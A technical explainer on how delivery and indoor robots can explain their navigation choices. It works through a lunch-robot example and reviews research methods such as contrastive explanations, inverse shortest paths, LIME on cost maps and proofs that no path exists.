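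The same loophole would arise with the lunch robot. If the route only had to touch Mill Street, the robot could drive one metre into it, turn round and take Park Path. That route has a cost of 582 if the first metre is clear, while the whole of Mill Street has a cost of 660, so a search for the lowest cost would choose the detour. The customer would then read in the app that going by Mill Street makes the trip two metres longer.

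### When the customer names no alternative

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three settings to find out what people ask about plans. They collected 168 questions, including 157 "why" questions, and classed 151 of the 168 as contrastive. Participants most often asked why an action was in the plan at all (75 questions). Only 35 questions were about why the plan used one action rather than another at a certain point.

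For a delivery, that would be "Why did it go through the park?" The constraint is then to avoid Park Path, and the planner finds the next-best route to use as the foil. With only two routes on the map, the foil is again Mill Street. On a real map, the next-best route may be a second path through the same park, 20 metres from the first, and the customer would learn nothing from comparing the two. The program therefore needs a broader constraint, such as avoiding the whole park.

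The question "Why did it come such a strange way?" is even vaguer. Krarup and colleagues suggest narrowing such questions over several rounds, in which the person adds a constraint each time she sees a new plan. Someone planning a warehouse shift may have the patience for that. A delivery app could instead show two or three other routes on a map and let the customer tap the one she expected.

Speed matters if an explanation takes several rounds. In their timing tests, Krarup and colleagues gave the planner three minutes for most problems and six for the hardest, because general planning with timed actions is difficult. Finding a route is much easier. A planner like Nav2 does it in a fraction of a second, and searching again takes about as long.

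Another way to deal with a missing foil is to guess what the person wanted. Korpan and Epstein (2018), in *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans*, did this for an indoor robot with a method called Why-Plan. (An earlier method of theirs, Why, explains the robot's single moves.) Why-Plan assumes that the person plans for one objective, H, such as the shortest path, while the robot plans for another, R, such as avoiding crowds. It makes a plan for each objective and scores both plans both ways:

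D_H = H(robot's plan) − H(person's plan)

D_R = R(robot's plan) − R(person's plan)

Each plan is the best one for its own objective, so D_H can't be negative and D_R can't be positive. Engineers choose ranges of numbers that correspond to phrases. For the office robot they were:

| | a bit | somewhat | a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_H (shorter) | up to 1 | above 1, up to 10 | above 10 |
| D_R (less crowded) | smaller than 500 | 500 to just under 1,500 | 1,500 or more |

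The second row leaves out the minus signs. In one case, D_H was 9.6 and D_R was −6,729. The robot said there might be a "somewhat shorter way" but added, "I think mine is a lot less crowded." When D_H is zero, the robot's route is as short as the person's, and the robot mentions only the crowd. When both are zero, the robot says its route is equally good in length and crowding.

Korpan and Epstein ran Why-Plan in a simulated office of 60 by 90 metres, where the robot travelled to 40 destinations. Why-Plan produced 3,327 explanations in an average of 4.9 milliseconds each, fast enough to have one ready whenever somebody asks. They had not yet tested the explanations on people, so their view that the wording is clear rests on their own reading.

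The lunch delivery shows two weaknesses. Here D_H is 120 and D_R is −80. With the office ranges, the robot would say that another route was a lot shorter but its own was a bit less crowded, which makes a sensible choice sound foolish. Engineers can fix that by choosing new ranges for street distances.

The other weakness is that D_R measures the difference in total cost, which includes the extra length. Here D_R is −80, but the crowding term alone differs by 200. Korpan and Epstein's crowd-avoiding planner also combines distance and crowding in the cost of each edge, so a phrase based on D_R can understate how much crowding the robot avoided. The program should compute the difference for each term and choose its phrase based on the difference in crowding.

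Why-Plan also depends on guessing H correctly. If a father wants the robot to stay away from his children's play area, for example, comparing its route with the shortest path won't answer his question.

### Showing what each improvement would cost

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, avoid the guess by showing an alternative for each objective on which the robot could have done better. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a planning model in which actions can have uncertain results.) Much like the Mill Street formula, their indoor robot's planner minimizes a weighted sum, in this case of travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, a penalty for driving through private areas.

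After the robot has chosen a plan, the method takes one quantity at a time and looks for a plan that improves it. For travel time, it sets a target below the chosen plan's time and searches for the plan with the lowest weighted sum that meets the target. It makes the weight on time very small in this search because the target already ensures the time saving. The resulting plan meets the target while worsening the other quantities as little as possible, judged by the robot's weights on them. The method then does the same for collisions and intrusiveness. If no plan can improve a quantity, the robot explains that the chosen plan already achieves the best possible value for it.

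If the target is any improvement at all, the method may return a route that saves two seconds and is otherwise identical. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore look for a noticeable improvement, but accept a smaller one if no route achieves that.

A fixed template turns each comparison into words. It describes what the robot could gain, how, what it would lose, and that the gain isn't worth the loss. Filled in for the lunch robot, it could read:

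"I could make the trip 120 metres shorter by taking Mill Street. However, I would have to drive through 100 metres of crowd. I decided not to do that because the shorter trip is not worth the crowding."

The explanation has no second paragraph because neither of the other routes is less crowded than Park Path or has fewer crossings. The template gives amounts in familiar units, such as minutes or collisions. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the robot reports the number of private or semi-private places on its route rather than a penalty score.

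Sukkerd and colleagues then tested whether people could use these explanations to judge a robot's decision. They recruited 106 people online and kept the data from 99. Each participant received a list of prices, such as a dollar per second of travel time, and had to treat it as their own preferences. Participants looked at three building maps, each showing a robot's proposed route for delivering a package, and decided whether the route was the best one according to their price list. The robot's weights matched the list in only half of the scenarios.

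Everyone saw the route and its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 participants also saw the comparisons. For those participants, the odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Odds are not the same as chances, and Sukkerd and colleagues blur the two when they describe these participants as 3.8 times more likely to be correct. Their regression coefficients imply the following chances for a typical participant on a typical question:

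| | Robot's weights match the person's | Robot's weights differ |
|---|---|---|
| Without comparisons | 68% | 44% |
| With comparisons | 89% | 75% |

People who saw only the robot's own route did worse than chance when the robot's priorities differed from theirs, and the mismatch had no detectable effect on their confidence. This is good evidence for comparisons because it measures people's decisions, not how much they liked the text. Real customers, however, don't have a list of how much each factor should count. Someone who has never considered how many extra metres a robot should travel to avoid a crowd will find it harder to decide whether it made the same trade-off she would.

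### The smallest change that would flip the choice

The question can also run the other way: what would have to be different for the robot to take Mill Street? With a crowding weight of w, Mill Street costs 460 + 100w and Park Path still costs 580, so Mill Street wins if w is below 1.2. With n crowded metres at the usual weight of 2, Mill Street costs 460 + 2n and wins if n is below 60. Other changes are possible too:

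| What changes | Actual value | Robot takes Mill Street if |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per crowded metre | 2 | it is below 1.2 |
| Crowded metres on Mill Street | 100 | there are fewer than 60 |
| Length of Park Path | 520 m | it is over 600 m |
| Penalty per crossing | 60 | never, as both routes have one |

An engineer can check any row by entering the new value and running the planner. With 59 crowded metres, for instance, Mill Street has a total of 578, two points lower than the other route, so the planner chooses it.

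The rows suit different people. The operator's message used the 60-metre figure, whereas the weight of 1.2 is for the engineers who set it. The smallest change depends on how the changes are measured. The first two are both cuts of 40%, but lengthening Park Path by 80 metres is a change of only 15%. By that measure the best explanation would be that Park Path is too short. Customers don't want that explanation, so somebody has to decide which quantities an explanation may change.

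Mathematicians call this kind of problem inverse optimisation. An ordinary route search starts from the weights of the edges, meaning the cost of each stretch of path, and finds the cheapest route. The inverse problem starts from the route that the person wanted and finds new weights, as close as possible to the old ones, that make it the cheapest. Let w be the list of old edge weights and w′ the new list. Let x′ be the person's route, written as a 1 for every edge it uses and a 0 for every other edge. The general form is:

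minimise the sum over all edges j of |w′_j − w_j|

subject to w′ · x′ ≤ w′ · x for every route x from start to destination, and w′ ≥ 0

Here w′ · x is the total new cost of route x. The condition requires the person's route to cost no more than any other, so ties count as success.

A city map has far too many routes to list, so an equivalent version of the problem gives every place a number that stands for the total weight remaining from there to the destination. This number must fall by exactly the edge's new weight across each edge of the person's route, and it may fall by at most the edge's weight across any other edge. If both conditions hold, no other route can have a lower total weight.

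If the method can alter any edge, it has too many answers. It could lower Mill Street's weight by 80 points, raise Park Path's by 80 points, or split the change between them. The total change is 80 in every case, so it can't be used to choose between the answers, and no answer includes a crowd as a reason.

Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, solve this by allowing changes only to things a person can recognise on the map. They use navigation meshes, which divide walkable ground into polygons and are common in robotics and computer games. Each polygon has a terrain type, "easy" or "hard", and each type has a weight per metre. Their method finds the fewest polygons whose type would have to change for the person's route to become the best. In one example, the robot goes round a building, and the user asks why it doesn't take a more direct way. The answer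 is a map marking two staircases that would have to be easy ground instead of hard.

Terrain types make the calculation harder because a polygon can only be easy or hard. Brandão and colleagues compared three ways of finding the answer, using a map of a university campus in Barcelona and an imaginary robot that runs errands and delivers packages. The map had 4,935 nodes and 6,056 edges.

| Polygons to change | Search through altered maps | One large optimisation | Rival routes added in turn |
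|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 s | 77 s | 0.5 s |
| 14 | 2,950 s | 82 s | 0.5 s |
| 37 | over an hour | 84 s | 1.6 s |

The search through altered maps changes one polygon at a time, then combinations of polygons, until the person's route becomes the best one. This is quick when two changes are enough but impractical when dozens are needed. The large optimisation considers the whole map at once, so it takes over a minute and more than two gigabytes of memory however many changes are needed.

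The fast method, which Brandão and colleagues call NISP#, first compares the person's route only with the route the robot chose. It finds the fewest map changes that make the person's route at least as good as the robot's, then runs an ordinary route search on the altered map. If another route is now best, the method adds it to the comparison and repeats both steps. None of the ten test problems needed more than four rounds, and memory use stayed at around 100 megabytes. All ten were on the same campus, whose map has far fewer nodes than a city's pavements would need. The test therefore shows how the running time grows with the length of the explanation, but not how it grows with the size of the map.

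Ties remained even with terrain types. The problem with 37 changes had 22 equally short solutions. Some routes are so long or winding that no change of terrain could make them the best. NISP# can then offer a similar route that it can explain, and prompt the person to confirm whether they meant that one.

Brandão and colleagues tested the explanations on 19 people with at least a year's experience of planning algorithms. Six times on each of two maps, participants guessed which of two routes was faster, then saw the right answer with an explanation. Some explanations showed one smallest change, some showed all the equally small ones, and some gave only the two routes' total times, such as 30 seconds and 35 seconds. With one smallest change, the median participant guessed right about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for total times. Participants were also more confident that they could alter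 the map to get the route they wanted, with a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for total times.

When people saw all the solutions, up to 27 of them, accuracy fell back to about 65%, no better than with totals alone. Brandão and colleagues suspect that people felt overwhelmed. These figures are only a first indication, because just 12 or 13 people, all expert users, saw each type of explanation. Totals alone were also easy to beat, since they give no reason for the route. Nobody in the study saw a term-by-term answer like "Mill Street had 100 crowded metres", so the results don't show whether the smallest change explains a route better than simple subtraction.

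### From terrain to roads, slopes and beliefs

Delivery robots move through streets, where closures and crowds matter more than staircases. In *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems*, Alsheeb and Brandão (2023) applied inverse optimisation to real roads within a kilometre of King's College London. Their method can reopen a closed road, reverse a one-way rule, remove congestion or lift a speed limit, and it looks for the fewest such changes. In one case, it explained that the user's route was not chosen because "Endell Street is currently closed" and Long Acre is one-way, both of which a person can check.

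A user can also ask a vaguer question, "Why not through here?", by marking one point on the map. A simple method joins the shortest route to that point with the shortest route onward from it, and explains why the robot didn't take the combined route. A fuller method tries many routes through the point. In one case, the simple method gave an explanation with 11 changes, while the fuller method searched for 20 seconds and found a route that needed only four. The simple method solved 71 of the 100 problems that the fuller method solved.

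But the four-change answer included the reason that "Strand is not closed to traffic". This is correct, because closing the Strand would have removed one of the alternatives to the route through the user's point. It is also confusing, because people normally assume a road is open. The method counts closing a major road as one change, the same as ignoring a one-way sign, and doesn't measure how unusual a change is.

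Speed limits raise a similar problem. One explanation was that Gray's Inn Road has a limit of 20 mph. A driver would take that to mean that a limit of 30 mph might have changed the route, but the method raises limits to 70 mph, the highest in the country. To avoid misleading the driver, the explanation would have to include the limit at which the choice of route changes, like the threshold of 60 crowded metres for Mill Street.

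*Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* (2024), from Graz University of Technology, takes the same approach off-road, where there are few reliable maps. Its explanations compare the recommended path with the one the user expected, based on terrain, elevation changes and the robot's abilities. A short user study found that these explanations helped people understand the planning. Pavement robots could give similar reasons for avoiding steep streets and high kerbs.

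A different belief can also be enough to change the robot's choice of route. *Generating high-quality explanations for navigation in partially-revealed environments* (2021) is about robots that look for a goal in a building they have only partly seen, and must estimate which unexplored room is likely to lead there. In one example, the explanation showed that the robot had greatly overestimated the chance that a classroom led to the goal, so its designers could see which estimate to correct. The route in the lunch delivery similarly depends on Robot 9's report of a crowd. If robots regularly avoid Mill Street because of reports that are out of date, the weight of 2 may be reasonable, and the company should look at how long it trusts a report.

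### Many small reasons

The lunch robot had one reason for its choice and one against. When a planner weighs a dozen terms, no single one may decide the choice. Suppose a robot takes a route 60 metres longer than the foil. The extra distance adds 60 points to the route's score, but the route saves 30 for slope, 25 for surface, 25 for kerbs and 20 for driveways, so it beats the foil by 40. "I avoided a slope" would be true, but the points saved on slope alone don't make up for the extra distance.

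The program can prevent this by adding reasons, largest first, until together they outweigh everything on the other side. Slope and surface total 55, which is too little, but kerbs bring the total to 80, which is enough. The answer needs all three reasons, although a designer might combine them into one phrase, such as "a smoother and flatter way". If the program still needs eight reasons after grouping, a short, accurate answer is that the two routes were close and many small differences decided between them.

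Long routes create a similar problem, because a robot that crosses a town passes dozens of junctions, and at most of them the alternative is clearly worse or makes little difference. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) proposes explaining only the critical states, the points where the choice of action greatly affects the plan's outcome. On the way to the customer's gate, the critical state would be the corner where Park Path and Mill Street split.

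### When the planner missed the better route

Subtraction assumes that the chosen route had the lowest total. Dijkstra's algorithm always finds such a route for the map and figures it receives, but many planners stop at a good route to save time. Krarup and colleagues point out that planners often return a valid plan rather than the best one. The second search may then find a route that obeys the customer's constraint and has a lower total than the one the robot took.

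Suppose the customer asks about a canal path and the second search gives it a cost of 540. A program built to defend the robot's choice would look for a term that favours Park Path and would probably find one, such as an extra crossing on the canal path. "I avoided a crossing" would then be true, but it wouldn't be why the robot chose Park Path. The program has to check the sign of the total difference in cost before it writes an explanation. If the foil has the lower cost, the faithful answer is that the planner didn't find the canal path, and a robot still on its way could switch to it.

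Chance can also decide between good routes. Some planners, including many for drones, try random points in space and connect them into a path. *Passage-traversing optimal path planning with sampling-based algorithms* (2025) notes that paths which are equally good on the main objective can differ considerably in length and shape from one run to the next, and it chooses the shortest of them. The program can then truthfully give the reason "it was the shortest of the equally safe ways". Without such a rule, a drone that passed to the left of a church may have had no reason to prefer the left, and the program should report a tie.

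### Weights that nobody can justify

Suppose the customer accepts that Mill Street was crowded but asks why a crowded metre should count as much as three clear ones. The robot can't answer that by running another search. The last sentence of Sukkerd and colleagues' template, which says that a gain isn't worth the loss, only restates the weights in words. The full explanation may be that an engineer chose the value 2 because the robots seemed to behave well with it.

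Inverse optimisation makes a weight of 2 easier to defend. Any weight above 1.2 would have produced the same route through the park, so the company only has to show that avoiding a crowded metre is worth at least 1.2 metres of extra travel, not that 2 is exactly right. That is a modest claim for a robot that frightens people or gets stuck in crowds. If the threshold had been 1.98, the route would have depended on setting the weight more precisely than anyone could justify, and the operator should know that the choice was nearly arbitrary.

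If the customer knows about the crowd and would still have preferred Mill Street, her own weight for a crowded metre is below the same threshold of 1.2, assuming she weighs distance and crossings as the planner does. Korpan and Epstein propose using Why-Plan this way, to infer from a person's route how they balance their objectives. The customer and the company may simply disagree about the weight, though. The weight also affects people on Mill Street who haven't ordered anything.

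### Routes shaped by other robots

Comparing a robot's own costs can fail completely when a company plans for the whole fleet at once. Take the delivery at ten at night, when the crowd has gone and Mill Street costs 460 against 580 for Park Path. This time robot 9 is coming the other way along Mill Street, on a stretch too narrow for two robots to pass. The fleet planner has three options:

| Option | Extra cost to the fleet |
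|---|---|
| Send the lunch robot through the park | 120 |
| Hold the lunch robot until robot 9 has passed | 150 |
| Send robot 9 another way | 200 |

The program sends the lunch robot through the park. If the customer asks why, and the program compares only her robot's two routes, it finds that Park Path was 120 points worse and had no advantages. This comparison misses the reason for the choice, which was robot 9's route.

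The second search must therefore include both robots. It keeps the lunch robot on Mill Street and lets the planner change everything else. The best remaining option is to wait, which scores 30 points worse for the fleet than the plan it chose. The customer could read: "Another robot was coming the other way along Mill Street and there was no room to pass. Going through the park was better than waiting." She doesn't need to know whose order the other robot was carrying.

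A program can lose this reason if it stores only the data each robot received. Suppose the fleet planner reserves Mill Street for robot 9 by marking it as closed on the lunch robot's map. The explanation "Mill Street was closed" would match the lunch robot's data, but a customer who had just walked down the street would rightly object that it was false. The log should record who closed the street to the robot and why.

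With dozens of robots, one constraint can change many routes, and the list of differences may be too long to read. Alsheeb and Brandão mention that researchers have extended explanations based on inverse shortest paths to teams of robots. The explanation is again a small change to the map, such as a wider passage on Mill Street that would have let both robots through.

An operator may simply want to know whether the robots will collide. Software can show her by splitting the fleet's plan into periods during which no two paths cross and drawing each period as a separate picture. She can then see at a glance that the lines in each picture don't touch. A planner can also search for plans that need fewer pictures and are therefore easier to check, but these plans tend to have longer paths.

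## Explaining stops, swerves and detours on the way

Once the lunch robot has set off along Park Path, its local planner repeatedly scores possible movements and picks the best one. The planner on the indoor robot in Halilović and Krivić (2024), *Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN*, ran every 200 milliseconds. At that rate, the lunch robot would choose a route once and then choose a movement about 1,450 times on its five-minute, 520-metre drive.

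In one possible case, a pram is standing in a delivery robot's path. The robot's planner adds up penalties for leaving the route, being near an obstacle and changing the steering. Just after the robot starts to turn, a father pulls the pram onto the grass.

| Time | Movement | Off the route | Near the pram | Change of steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Straight on | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
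| 0.0 s | Bear left | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.6 s | Straighten up | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.6 s | Keep left | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The robot first turns left because of the pram. Turning lowers the pram penalty by 7 points and raises other penalties by only 6. By 0.6 seconds, the pram penalty is the same whether the robot keeps left or straightens up, so the pram can't explain that choice. The robot keeps left only because straightening up would mean steering again.

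A bystander who sees a swerve asks one question about it, but the correct answer can change during the swerve. For example, "It went round the pram" is right for the start but wrong for the end. Subtracting one movement's score from another's, term by term, still works as it did for whole routes. However, it now gives a new set of small differences five times a second, and a real planner compares far more than two movements.

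### WHY and its Advisors

Attaching a reason in words to each of these scores from the start makes them easier to report. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017), the predecessor of Why-Plan, did this for an indoor robot.

The robot's control program, SemaFORR, alternates between choosing a forward move and choosing a turn on the spot. It applies fixed rules first. If the target is in view with nothing in the way, the robot goes towards it, and another rule vetoes any move that ends too close to an obstacle. When the rules leave several moves open, eleven small programs called Advisors give each move a score from 0 to 10. Every Advisor has one rationale. Greedy favours moves towards the target, for instance, and Explorer favours unfamiliar places. SemaFORR adds up the scores and takes the move with the highest total, breaking ties at random:

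C_k = c_1k + c_2k + … + c_nk

Here c_ik is the score that Advisor i gives to move k, and n is the number of Advisors.

A high score isn't always a reason for the choice, because an Advisor may give 9 or 10 to nearly everything. WHY therefore measures how far a move's score stands out from the same Advisor's other scores:

t_ik = (c_ik − mean of Advisor i's scores) ÷ standard deviation of Advisor i's scores

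Korpan and colleagues give an example with four Advisors and four moves. Move 4 is a drive forward of 1.6 metres.

| Advisor | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | t for move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (get close to the target) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| ElbowRoom (keep away from obstacles) | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Convey (use spots that many earlier trips crossed) | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
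| Explorer (go somewhere new) | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

Greedy and ElbowRoom both give move 4 the full 10 points, but ElbowRoom's t is only half as large because it scores moves 2 and 3 almost as high. WHY then turns a t above 1.5 into the phrase "really want" and a t between 0.75 and 1.5 into "want". The matching negative ranges become "really don't want" and "don't want", and WHY leaves out any Advisor whose t is between −0.75 and 0.75. For move 4, the robot begins "Although I don't want to go somewhere I've been", and adds that it decided to move forward a lot "because I want to get close to our target".

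That sentence gives the main reason correctly but names the wrong objection. Move 4 beat move 3 by one point. Greedy scored move 4 higher than move 3 by 9 points and ElbowRoom by 1, while Convey scored it lower by 8 and Explorer by 1. Convey nearly changed the result, but the sentence mentions Explorer because WHY compares each Advisor's score for the chosen move with that Advisor's average over all the moves, not with its score for the runner-up.

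WHY gives better answers when the person names an alternative. For each Advisor, it subtracts one move's t value from the other's, and it keeps the Advisors whose values differ by more than 1. For "Why not move 3?", that leaves Greedy in favour of move 4 (a difference of 1.92) and Convey against it (−1.81). The robot would answer that move 3 had the advantage of a well-used spot, but that it felt "slightly more" strongly about move 4, which gets closer to the target. For a close decision, a program could use the runner-up as the alternative even if nobody has asked about it.

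WHY also answers "How sure are you?" It combines a measure of agreement among the Advisors, G, with a measure of how far the winning total stands out, T:

p = C_k ÷ 10n

G = 2p(1 − p)

T = (C_k − mean of the totals) ÷ standard deviation of the totals

confidence = (0.5 − G) × T

A low G is meant to show agreement. For move 4, p is 0.55, G is about 0.50 and T is 0.66, so confidence is close to zero and the robot says, "I'm not sure about my decision because my reasons conflict."

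G is flawed because it depends only on the total points a move receives. Two Advisors that both give a move 5 points produce the same G as two that give it 10 and 0, although the first pair agree completely. If every Advisor gives the winning move 1 point out of 10, G is 0.18, which corresponds to "I've got many reasons" in WHY's phrase list. A robot left with only bad moves by the obstacles around it could therefore claim many reasons for a move that no Advisor favours.

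Korpan and colleagues ran WHY in a simulated office while the robot travelled to 230 destinations. WHY explained nearly 108,000 decisions, about 470 per trip, in an average of 2.52 milliseconds each. When the Advisors made the decision, the robot would have called itself "not" sure 55% of the time and "really" sure 2.4% of the time. Nobody checked whether the unsure moves turned out worse than the others, so a companion could not tell how seriously to take the robot's doubt.

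No people took part in the evaluation. Korpan and colleagues set the boundaries between phrases by looking through thousands of decisions, and planned to adjust them later with human subjects. They calculated a readability index, which put the text at about an American sixth-grade level (age 11 or 12), but the index is based on the length of words and sentences and doesn't measure whether an explanation is true.

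An engineer could write similar phrases for the lunch robot's penalties, and those explanations would be based on the numbers that produced the movement. Korpan and colleagues also suggest running WHY alongside another control program and explaining that program's moves with whichever Advisors happen to support them. This is much riskier because Greedy might well support a turn that the other program made to avoid a pothole, and the explanation "I want to get close to our target" would then be plausible but not faithful.

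### Removing obstacles to find the one that bent the path

When the planner's scores aren't available, a program can still experiment with the planner's input. Halilović and Krivić do this with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a general method that explains one output of a program by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results. They alter the small cost map that the local planner reads.

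LIME first divides the obstacles on the map into segments. It then makes altered copies in which some segments have become free space, and runs the planner on each copy with the same route, robot outline and current speed. For every resulting path it measures the deviation, by taking the distance from each point to the nearest point of the route and adding these up. Finally it fits a linear model. For a path with a bin, a pram and a scooter on it, the model would be:

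deviation ≈ b₀ + b₁ × bin + b₂ × pram + b₃ × scooter

Each obstacle counts as 1 if it is on the map and 0 if LIME has removed it. The program colours an obstacle green if its coefficient is positive, which means that it made the robot deviate from its route. It colours an obstacle red if the coefficient is negative, which means that the robot would have deviated further without it.

The table shows two invented layouts on Park Path. In the first, the obstacles are far enough apart for the robot to deal with them one by one. In the second, the pram stands in the middle of the path with the bin to its left and the scooter to its right.

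| Obstacles left on the map | Deviation, spread out (m) | Deviation, side by side (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Bin | 1 | 0 |
| Pram | 4 | 2 |
| Scooter | 0 | 0 |
| Bin and pram | 5 | 2 |
| Bin and scooter | 1 | 0 |
| Pram and scooter | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 5 | 10 |

When the obstacles are spread out, the model fits perfectly, with coefficients of 1 for the bin, 4 for the pram and 0 for the scooter, so "I moved over mainly because of a pram" is a good explanation.

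The robot has to go over the grass only when the bin and the scooter are both there, side by side. If either is missing, it passes the pram on the free side. A linear model fitted with equal weight on all eight maps gives coefficients of 4 for the pram and 2 each for the bin and the scooter, with b₀ at −2. An operator would take this to mean that moving the bin would shorten the detour by 2 metres, but moving it would actually shorten the detour by 8.

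LIME normally gives more weight to altered maps that resemble the real one, which pushes the coefficients towards the results of removing one obstacle at a time. Those results are 10 metres for the pram and 8 each for the bin and the scooter. Each figure is correct for removing that obstacle alone, but they add up to 26 metres for a 10-metre detour, so they can't be read as shares of the detour. Removing obstacles one at a time can also miss the cause altogether. If the scooter were parked directly behind the pram, the robot would still have to swerve with either one gone, so neither would seem to matter.

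The program can catch the problem by checking the model against the real map. Here the model predicts a deviation of 6 metres, but the planner produced one of 10. When the gap is that large, the program should test groups of obstacles and report the group: "A pram was in the way, and a bin and a scooter blocked both sides of it." Testing every combination takes eight runs of the planner for three obstacles but 1,024 for ten, so on a busy pavement the program would have to test only the nearest few.

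Halilović and Krivić tried the method on a wheeled robot at a doorway in their lab. In one case, a rubbish bin suddenly blocked the doorway on the robot's route, and the robot used another doorway beside it. The explanation showed both nearby obstacles in green, with the bin in a stronger shade, because the robot would have kept to its route without the bin. In another case, the wall on the left of an open doorway was red because it helped keep the robot on its path.

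Stops need a different measurement because a robot that halts on its line behind a pram hasn't deviated, so every coefficient would be zero. The program could instead fit the model to the distance the robot covers in the next second. The method also needs a planner that always returns the same path for the same map, which is why Halilović and Krivić avoided planners that pick paths at random. With a random planner, the path might change by chance when the program removes the pram from the map, and the explanation would wrongly attribute the change to the pram.

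### When there is no way through

Sometimes the robot can't find a path, and the customer wants to know why her lunch hasn't come. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) treats explanations of failure separately from contrastive ones. A contrastive explanation compares the chosen path with another, and when planning fails there is no chosen path.

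"The way was blocked" is easy for a robot to report, but it is often wrong. In one test in *Local-Minimum Escaper* (2026), a widely used local planner, DWA, got stuck in a local minimum, a spot where none of the movements it considers looks better than staying put. The same planner got through once a second program gave it intermediate points to aim for, so a way round existed. The map can be wrong too. The robot in *NavPatch* (2026) uses a vision-language model to correct its cost map, and in some tests it had to drive through a curtain that its sensors had recorded as an obstacle. Without the correction, the robot would have been wrong to report "no way through", even though its map showed none.

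A program needs proof before it can report that no path exists. A search like Dijkstra's provides that proof if it checks every place reachable from the start without finding the destination, and the blocked edges around that area show where the barrier is. A planner that connects random points can't prove it by itself, because a path may still exist when its time runs out.

Li, Siva and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, run a planner that samples points at random alongside a search for a proof that no path exists. The search sorts the planner's points into those with a known connection to the goal and those without, then trains a classifier to draw a boundary between the two groups. The program turns this boundary into a polygon. If every side of the polygon lies entirely inside obstacles, the robot cannot cross it to get from the start on one side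 to the goal on the other. The program then draws the polygon on the map as the explanation.

The obstacles in this work include people's privacy. Robots carry cameras and microphones, and in a hospital they could record a consultation or a change of bandages. Li and colleagues argue that handling the recordings carefully isn't enough, because people have trouble judging what a robot collects, so the robot should stay away from such scenes. Their planner puts a circle round each person and treats it as solid:

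blocked area = physical obstacles together with every person's privacy circle

For the experiment, the researchers set the radius of the circles at 1.5 metres in offices, 1.25 in a common room and 1 in the hallway. They argue for explaining the failure with a picture because a visitor can't see the edge of a privacy circle the way she can see a shut door, and the circle's size can change from room to room.

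In 450 simulated trials with groups of two or three people in random positions, the planner found a path in 425 and proved in the other 25 that none existed. Nineteen of those 25 trials were in the hallway. Finding a path took 0.07 seconds on average. Proving there was none took 1.63 seconds, more than twenty times as long, though Li and colleagues describe it as slightly longer. They haven't yet tested whether people understand the pictures.

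The polygon shows one barrier, but there may be others. If the people in the hallway moved aside, a locked door further on could still stop the robot. A program can check for other barriers by removing the first one from the map and searching again. The proof also assumes a robot that can slide in any direction. If such a robot has no path, neither does a pavement robot of the same shape, but a pavement robot can also get stuck where the sliding robot would get through.

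For deliveries, the picture itself may compromise people's privacy. Suppose a drone won't lower a parcel into a shared garden because two neighbours are talking there. A map with a circle round each of them would show the customer exactly where they are. The message "There are people too close to the drop-off point" would give the reason without revealing their positions. Li and colleagues admit that the robot has to detect and locate people before it can avoid them, and that someone may step into the corridor after the robot has accepted a command, when it is too late to refuse.

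### Explanations that arrive after the plan has changed

The robot in *Less Is More* (2026) plans six times a second. When a person carrying a large mat kept blocking its path, it switched to other routes, sometimes moving sideways or backwards. A spoken description of its direction could have been out of date before the listener heard all of it.

The methods in this section differ greatly in speed. The times come from different computers and tasks, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

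| Explanation | Time to produce |
|---|---|
| WHY, one move | 0.0025 s |
| Neural network that imitates LIME | 0.25 s |
| Proof that no path exists | 1.6 s on average |
| LIME on the local map | Too long for a planner that runs every 0.2 s |

WHY is fast enough to explain every decision during movement, but LIME is too slow because it has to run the planner again for each altered map. Halilović and Krivić therefore used LIME to colour a set of maps in advance and trained a neural network on 240 of them to produce the coloured picture directly. The network makes four pictures a second, slightly fewer than the five plans a second the planner makes.

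The network also never runs the planner. It estimates the picture LIME would have produced, so where LIME misjudges a bin and a scooter that matter only together, a network that imitates it well will repeat the mistake. Halilović and Krivić judged the pictures by eye. They found some blurring but thought the meaning was preserved, and they had not tested the network systematically in very complex surroundings. The network may be good enough for watching a robot in a lab, but an operator who needs to know why a robot left the pavement should get the slower answer from the planner itself.

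To explain a robot's decision later, a program needs the local map, the route, the robot's speed and the planner's settings from that moment. The robot can store these as it drives, and a computer at the depot can then repeat the decision with obstacles removed from the map.

A person walking with a robot can't wait that long. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot guide dog that speaks as it leads someone down a hallway. Every two or three seconds, a language model receives the detected obstacles and, in two of the three versions, the planned path, then writes at most eight words. Meanwhile, Nav2 keeps updating the path. At the lunch robot's speed, a robot would travel more than five metres and make fifteen new plans in three seconds, and speaking eight words takes about three seconds more.

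In both versions that included the path, the robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. Young and colleagues don't identify the cause. One possible cause is the original route, which the language model received along with the current path. The original route stayed fixed throughout the walk, so it could still include a turn the robot no longer needed. The robot also sometimes lost track of its position in the uniform hallway.

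Twelve people tried the guide dog, two of them blind or visually impaired and ten sighted people wearing eye masks. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 3.74 when the robot described obstacles and its path every three seconds, and 3.26 when it did so every two seconds. The faster version also gave the language model four camera frames at a time instead of one, so either or both changes could explain the lower score. The two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded by the faster version.

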